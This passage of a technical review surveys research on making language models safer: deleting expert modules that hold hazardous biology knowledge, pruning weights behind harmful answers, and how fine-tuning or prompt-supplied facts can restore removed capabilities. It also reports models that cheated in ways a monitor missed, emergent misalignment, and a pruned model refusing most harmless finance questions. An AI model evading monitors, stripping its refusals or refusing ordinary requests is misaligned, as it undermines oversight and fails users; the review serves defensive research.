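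2. Separate the two kinds of knowledge. Train on both kinds of text, but let dangerous text change only the new experts and general text change only the original ones. Switch the new experts off for general text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The router learns from both, with penalties for sending too little dangerous text or too much general text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
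4. Clean up what remains with a light round of RMU.
5. Reattach the new experts, fine-tune the whole model as an assistant, and delete them again before release.

Masking the updates, as in step 2, is enough during pretraining because it keeps dangerous knowledge out of the shared weights. In a finished model, the shared weights already contain that knowledge. On one model, Intern-S2, masking alone left WMDP biology accuracy at 68.4% after the deletion. Switching off the new experts for general text and adding the router penalties lowered it to 64.3%.

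In four of the six tests, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, Jin and colleagues kept the new experts fixed during step 2, so these experts learned nothing new and were still almost exact copies of old ones. The method moved the dangerous knowledge by sending dangerous text to the copies while the same knowledge faded from the originals. In the biology tests, the new experts' share of the routing weight on dangerous text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

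### How much removal survives fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology in percent. The REX scores are for the model with the new experts deleted.

| Model | Original | RMU, before fine-tuning | RMU, after | REX, before fine-tuning | REX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
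| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

To compare methods that start from different scores, we can calculate how much of the original removal is left:

share kept = (original − after fine-tuning) ÷ (original − before fine-tuning)

On Qwen3.5, REX kept about 80%, calculated as (83.2 − 42.8) ÷ (83.2 − 32.4). RMU kept about 13%, calculated as (83.2 − 78.3) ÷ (83.2 − 44.1). REX did about as well on Gemma 4, keeping 83%, but it kept only 53% on Intern-S2. A score of 55% is far above guessing, so the Intern-S2 model would still retain a good deal of hazardous biology knowledge at release. RMU kept 3% on the same model.

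Among the methods that had left the model usable, REX also had the lowest scores after fine-tuning in all three cybersecurity tests. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 1.5 points on Gemma 4 to 13.3 points on Qwen3.5.

With the new experts attached, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on WMDP biology, close to the 84.0% of an ordinary fine-tuned copy. So, as with GRAM, a developer could keep the full model for trusted users.

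### Which steps do the work

The headline scores combine deletion, cleanup and the unusual way of fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues also tested these separately, again on WMDP biology.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup of the original model only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
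| Cleanup only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and cleanup, then fine-tuning without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Deletion and cleanup, then fine-tuning with the new experts attached | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Before fine-tuning, most of the drop in accuracy comes from the cleanup, which is ordinary RMU. Deleting the experts alone lowered accuracy on Qwen3.5 only to 62.9%. Fine-tuning the cleaned model without the new experts brought accuracy back to 63.0%, almost the same as after deletion alone. The same thing happened on Intern-S2. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the cleanup but not the deletion, although some of the cleanup seems to have lasted on Gemma 4.

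To check whether the choice of experts mattered, Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of original experts at random from Intern-S2, before any cleanup, and repeated this five times. Accuracy on WMDP biology averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before the deletion. Deleting the new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%. The two kinds of deletion had almost the same effect on general knowledge.

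This rules out the idea that deleting any eight experts per layer would have had the same effect. But most experts chosen at random probably do little for biology. A harder comparison would skip the separation training and delete the original experts that the router picks most often for dangerous biology. That would show how much the training adds beyond finding the right experts.

### Losses in nearby subjects

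REX did not cut out dangerous biology cleanly. Jin and colleagues separated the ten biology and health subjects in a general knowledge test from the other subjects. The table shows percent accuracy before and after deletion and cleanup.

| Model | Biology and health, before | Biology and health, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
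| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

The models lost nearly 20 points or more in subjects that doctors and students would want to ask about. The overall score reflects little of this loss because biology and health make up only 15% of the questions. Fine-tuning restored 6 to 9 points. Removing cybersecurity did similar damage to computer science, where Qwen3.5's score fell from 81.8% to 58.5%.

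RMU spared these subjects in one model but not in another. Applied alone to Intern-S2, RMU left accuracy in biology and health at 85.8%, but on Gemma 4 it lowered accuracy to 60.4%, about as far as REX did. Jin and colleagues interpret the Intern-S2 result as a sign that RMU suppresses answers to the dangerous questions and leaves the surrounding knowledge in place, while deletion removes both. If they are right, a more lasting removal partly requires these losses, since a model that still knows the neighboring biology can use it to relearn what was removed. On Gemma 4, though, RMU did the same damage as REX, and fine-tuning still reversed most of the removal. The size of the loss also depends on which text the researchers labeled as dangerous. A narrower set might have spared more medical knowledge, but perhaps left more hazardous knowledge behind.

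### Retraining after release

The strong results after fine-tuning depend on the new experts being attached during those 250 million tokens, a condition only the developer controls. The router could send anything related to the dangerous subject to those experts, so much of what the model relearned went into parts that the researchers then deleted. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so any relearning would take place in the remaining weights.

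Jin and colleagues also removed all life-science material from the fine-tuning data. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an attacker who retrains the released model on dangerous text. The 42.8% for Qwen3.5 therefore applies only to the model as released.

The version fine-tuned without the new experts comes closest to an outsider's position. Its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, and about 40% of the removal survived, half as much as the headline figure. The training data contained no biology, so the model can hardly have learned the answers during fine-tuning. It also didn't just get better at taking tests, since the same training raised the original model's score by less than a point. By Deeb and Roger's reasoning, the knowledge behind most of that rise must already have been in the remaining weights.

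Their retraining test would be a good next step for REX. Researchers could fine-tune the released model on some of the dangerous facts and check whether it recovers others, searching over training settings as a determined attacker would. They should also run the same attack on a model trained on filtered data, to measure how fast a model learns the subject when it has nothing to recover.

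## Can one model have both redundant safety and removable capabilities?

Fail-closed training gives a model backup pathways to refusal, and gradient routing confines the model's knowledge of a subject to weights that the developer can delete. Ordinary training offers neither kind of control. None of the studies of these methods combined them in one network, so it is unclear whether a developer can use both. The methods could interfere with each other if refusal and dangerous capabilities rely on the same weights.

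### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers and have little other use. Their method has three steps:

1. Disable a chat model's refusals and collect its answers to 412 harmful requests.
2. Score every weight by the average of weight × gradient on those answers. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answers less likely.
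3. Exclude the weights that matter most for ordinary instructions, then set the most negative of the rest to zero.

Wei and colleagues used almost the same score to find safety weights but ignored its sign. Keeping the sign separates weights that promote harmful answers from weights that suppress them.

Zeroing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply cut harmful answers in three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the pruned models usually went back to refusing. When they also disabled refusal, the models often produced repetitive nonsense. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

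How much pruning reduces harmful answers depends on the test. Orgad and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. In both tests below, they disabled refusal and supplied a harmful opening. On requests from the same collection they had used to find the weights to prune, scores fell by 82 to 95%, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most five points. On 150 requests from another collection, the pruned Llama 3.1 8B still scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 before pruning. The pruned Qwen2.5 models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

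Weights identified using one kind of harm also mattered for others. Zeroing the weights that supported answers about malware also made the model produce less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. Malware and hate speech require very different knowledge, so the shared weights probably support something more general, such as the ability to go along with a harmful request.

### The separation grows with safety training

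To find out where this separation comes from, Orgad and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. The table gives the largest percentage reduction in harmfulness they achieved while losing at most ten points of trivia accuracy. They supplied a harmful opening in every test.

| Training stage | Refusal left intact | Refusal disabled |
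|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1 | not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7 | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6 | not tested |
| Imitating good answers | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Learning to prefer good answers to bad ones | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

After OLMo's imitation stage, zeroing the weights mostly strengthened refusal, so the effect shrank when refusal was disabled. After preference training, zeroing them also damaged the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Mistral 7B, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembled OLMo after the imitation stage, with a reduction of 39.7% when refusal was disabled.

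The comparison doesn't isolate safety training as the cause, because each OLMo stage also added other training. Ten points is a large loss for models that started at 33 to 45% on the trivia test. But if Orgad and colleagues are right, ordinary safety training already changes how a model stores harmful behavior, in ways developers don't choose.

That training left refusal concentrated in fewer layers than harmful answers, which is not ideal for developers. Orgad and colleagues could disable refusal by zeroing weights in only five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16% of each model. No such narrow band existed for harmful answers. In Llama they had to prune across half the layers to get the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. Still, a tiny share of the weights was critical to harmful answers.

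### What remains after the cut

A model can lose much of its ability to write harmful answers and still recognize harm. The pruned Llama identified all the harmful requests in one test, and its explanations of why requests were harmful scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. But the share of harmless requests it classified as harmful rose from 2% to 32%. It also refused to explain harm unless the researchers supplied the start of an explanation. Its refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%.

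Factual knowledge did not separate from other behavior in the same way. When Orgad and colleagues zeroed the weights most important for answering trivia questions, trivia accuracy and harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. Other capabilities might separate better, but this result gives no reason to expect that a developer could use the same method to remove virology knowledge from a finished model.

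Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of their harmful output. Some of the recovered answers copied the format of a harmful answer without usable content, and a judge model rated them less useful to an attacker than the unpruned models' answers. Still, 30 examples can't teach the details of five kinds of harm, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

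The method therefore weakens a model's ability to turn what it knows into a harmful answer. This could help a company that keeps the weights private, but it doesn't remove a dangerous capability the way data filtering does. The results do support one part of the case for combining redundant safety with removable capabilities. The weights behind harmful answers barely overlapped with those behind refusal, so changing one set need not destroy the other.

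### A bad disposition that developers want to remove

Developers want to remove some tendencies as well as capabilities. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. After learning to give bad medical advice, one of Orgad and colleagues' models suggested that a user fed up with their husband should steal from him.

Emergent misalignment is a hard case for any rule that would spread dispositions across the network and concentrate capabilities. Like refusal, it is a disposition, but developers want refusal to survive damage and emergent misalignment to be easy to delete.

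Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent the bad disposition from forming. They fine-tuned a copy of a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice and used its answers to 1,000 other questions to find the weights that supported those answers. They zeroed those weights in the original model, then fine-tuned it on the same bad advice. The pruned model learned to give the bad advice as well as an unpruned one did, but was less likely to misbehave in other contexts. Zeroing the weights found with one subject, such as medicine, usually also helped when the bad advice was about another, such as extreme sports or finance. Zeroing the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, so harmful answers and this broader misbehavior seem to have different causes inside the model.

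Removing the disposition after it has formed may be harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three kinds of weight edit left the disposition in place, and that suppressing it at runtime removed only about a third of it. Interventions during training worked better but somewhat reduced the model's abilities. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports more success after training from replacing the output of a few attention heads with that of the original model. Three of the five most important heads were the same in three separately fine-tuned models. The check for side effects used only 30 mathematics questions.

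Redundancy can also make unwanted behavior harder to block. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), training that blocked some internal features prevented emergent misalignment at first, but the misalignment returned through other directions when training continued. Blocking more features reduced it again. All these results call for some caution because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

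A developer who can spot the bad behavior during training can plan to remove it. Ward and Hu (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did this for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Models penalized for the cheating a monitor caught learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. Ward and Hu instead let the flagged examples change only a set of extra weights, which they deleted after training. This reduced or stopped the cheating and kept the improvement on the intended tasks, in models with up to 8 billion weights.

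The same routing that isolates virology can isolate a bad habit, but only if the developer can label enough examples of the habit while the model is learning it. Even then, deleting the habit protects mainly against accidents in the developer's own training, because an attacker who wanted a badly behaved model could train the habit back in with a few thousand examples.

### The asymmetry argument

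Refusal and dangerous knowledge may differ in how easily an attacker can restore what the developer wanted to prevent. If so, a developer has a reason to treat them differently:

1. A model that refuses a harmful request can often already answer it.
2. Undoing the refusal only changes which of its possible responses the model gives, so it takes little data.
3. A model without the necessary knowledge cannot give a useful answer, whether or not it refuses.
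4. Restoring that knowledge takes data that carry it, and an attacker will find those data hard to get or slow to learn from.

It would follow that removing knowledge protects a released model better than strengthening its refusals.

Tests in which 100 or fewer harmful examples undid refusal support the first two premises well. The third premise is nearly true by definition, but a developer can rarely be sure that knowledge is absent. A model that fails a test of the knowledge may still have it, as the retraining tests by Deeb and Roger showed. It is safest to assume knowledge is absent when it never entered the training data.

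The fourth premise makes one claim about speed and another about data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about speed. It proves that a model with no information about a subject won't necessarily learn it slowly, and constructs a simple model that has no information about its target but learns it in a single training step. How fast a model learns also depends on how its weights are arranged, so two models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds.

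They then retested two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained both on hazardous-biology questions for 293 steps, then measured accuracy on those questions and on held-out questions.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rearranged weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rearranging the weights did not by itself change the filtered model's outputs, but it removed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on the held-out ones. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance attributed to filtering was an artifact of how the weights were arranged. This conclusion is too strong, since the rearranged model still trailed on held-out questions and the test was much shorter than the original attacks of up to 10,000 steps. But the result does mean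 that the number of training steps a model withstands is a poor guarantee of its resistance.

Better training can slow relearning somewhat. *DETER* (2026) filters the data and also suppresses a subject during pretraining. In tests with medicine, this made the subject substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did.

### Knowledge that attackers can get elsewhere

We can separate speed from access to data by writing the attacker's cost as a sum:

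cost of restoring a capability = cost of getting the data + cost of training on them

An attacker who wants to remove refusal can easily get the data and needs little computing time. Restoring missing knowledge can also take little computing time. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the long attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. In that case, most of the protection must come from the difficulty of getting the data.

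Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the data are public. Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of proteins, much as chat models predict words. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights, leaving out viral proteins and their close relatives. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but left them about as good at predicting other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance. This cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, several times as much as for a model with 650 million weights.

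These tests measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, but they show that filtering offers little lasting protection when anyone can download both the model and the missing data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that such filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. Preparing good training data for a chat model may be much harder, because weapons expertise isn't available as a ready-made public database.

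A model may also infer missing knowledge from permitted material. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model identified the city as Paris and answered questions about it, though no training example had named it. A model could similarly piece together dangerous facts from hints scattered through harmless documents that pass a filter.

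Biology models give mixed evidence on how far such inference goes. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between them shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09 in correlation. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that genome models in some cases quickly regained excluded knowledge by generalizing between species of the same genus. How well a knowledge gap holds therefore depends on how closely the permitted material resembles what the developer left out.

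Someone who can supply the removed knowledge in the prompt doesn't need to restore it in the model, so *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect unlearning is not enough. The asymmetry argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that is scarce, hard to infer and too extensive to paste into a prompt. Practical know-how for building a weapon may meet those conditions. When knowledge doesn't meet them, as with a published virus sequence, the model still needs to refuse harmful requests that use it.

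### Must a model understand a danger to refuse it?

If a model could only refuse what it understands, removing dangerous knowledge would weaken refusal. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. One of their filters removed whole documents from the training data, and another removed only the medical tokens. They then fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion weights to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

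The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Detailed medical knowledge was therefore unnecessary for refusing medical questions, but how the researchers removed that knowledge affected whether the model could tell those questions from ordinary requests.

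Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to draw distinctions within it. Their filtered models had trouble separating text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A chat model trained without virology text might likewise learn to refuse all questions about viruses but struggle to tell a vaccine question from a weapons question. This confusion does little harm when the model has no useful answer to either, but it does more when a researcher supplies a paper and asks for a summary.

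Toxic language gives the opposite result. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained on more toxic text detected toxicity better and were easier to train afterward not to produce it. Too much toxic text reduced this benefit. Toxicity depends on how people use familiar words, so a model can't detect it by checking for an unfamiliar subject.

Understanding harm does not guarantee refusal in existing models either. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed the refusal direction from an OLMo model, which stopped it from refusing but changed its score on a test of moral judgment by only two points.

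Removing a capability harms safety mostly by weakening the model's judgment. A model without knowledge of virology cannot reliably explain why a request about viruses is dangerous or check another model's answer about them. A company can cover this gap with a separate monitor that has the missing knowledge, but only while it keeps the model's weights private.

### Building both into one network

The evidence so far suggests, but does not establish, that one model can have both. Rathi and Radford taught models trained on filtered data to refuse, and Orgad and colleagues found little overlap between the weights for refusal and those for harmful answers. But the biosecurity version of TAR made a model answer harmful requests more often, so protecting one part of a model can weaken another.

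Deleting a module could also remove some of the model's refusals. Suppose a developer trains a model with a virology module and then, with the module switched on, teaches the model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses. The module might learn part of the refusal behavior, which would then be deleted along with the virology knowledge. The model might then help someone who supplied the missing facts in a prompt. To prevent this, the developer could let refusal examples change only the core, and switch the module on and off at random during safety training.

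Researchers could test this by training four versions of one model, with or without a removable module and with ordinary or fail-closed refusal training. They would check whether the backups still worked after the module was deleted, and whether fail-closed training made virology harder to remove. If the version with both the module and fail-closed training did as well on each test as the versions with only one of them, premise 4 would no longer be a reason against combining them.

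### A virology module under three kinds of access

Suppose the combination works and a company has a chat model with redundant refusal and a removable virology module like those in GRAM. The best arrangement depends on what customers can do with the model.

| Access | Safety | Virology capability | Who holds the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Redundant refusal, an adjustable control and outside monitors | On for approved users, off for everyone else | The company |
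| Fine-tuning service | Redundant refusal, with screening before training and repair afterward | Off in finished copies, except for approved customers | The company |
| Released weights | Redundant refusal, with no reliance on a switch or monitor | Deleted before release | The company, or nobody |

An attacker with prompt access may type the same question as a vaccine researcher. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the model's only information about users is what they write about themselves, which may be false. The company therefore has to check who its customers are and switch the module on only for those it approves. An unapproved attacker who gets past the refusals reaches a model that is poor at virology. Refusals and monitoring matter most for approved users, because their accounts give access to the full capability and could be stolen.

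A customer could fine-tune the model on virology texts to teach it what the missing module contained. The company could screen the texts and limit how long training runs. It could also attach the module during training and delete it afterward, as in REX. The REX tests used no biology in that training, so virology texts would be a harder case. An approved laboratory could keep the module attached to its copy of the model, provided that copy stays on the company's servers.

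Before releasing weights, the company deletes the module. An attacker then has to find the data and retrain the model, or supply the facts in prompts. Redundant refusal makes prompt-based attacks harder, but TamperBench gives little reason to expect it to stop someone who deliberately trains the refusal away.

If the company keeps the module for approved users, a thief would need to steal only the module. In the GRAM model with 800 million weights, each module had 49 million, about 6% of the total. If the thief published the module, anyone with the matching open-weight core could attach it and recover the virology capability without any virology data. The company could prevent this by training the open model separately on filtered data, but it would then pay for the second training run that the module was supposed to make unnecessary.
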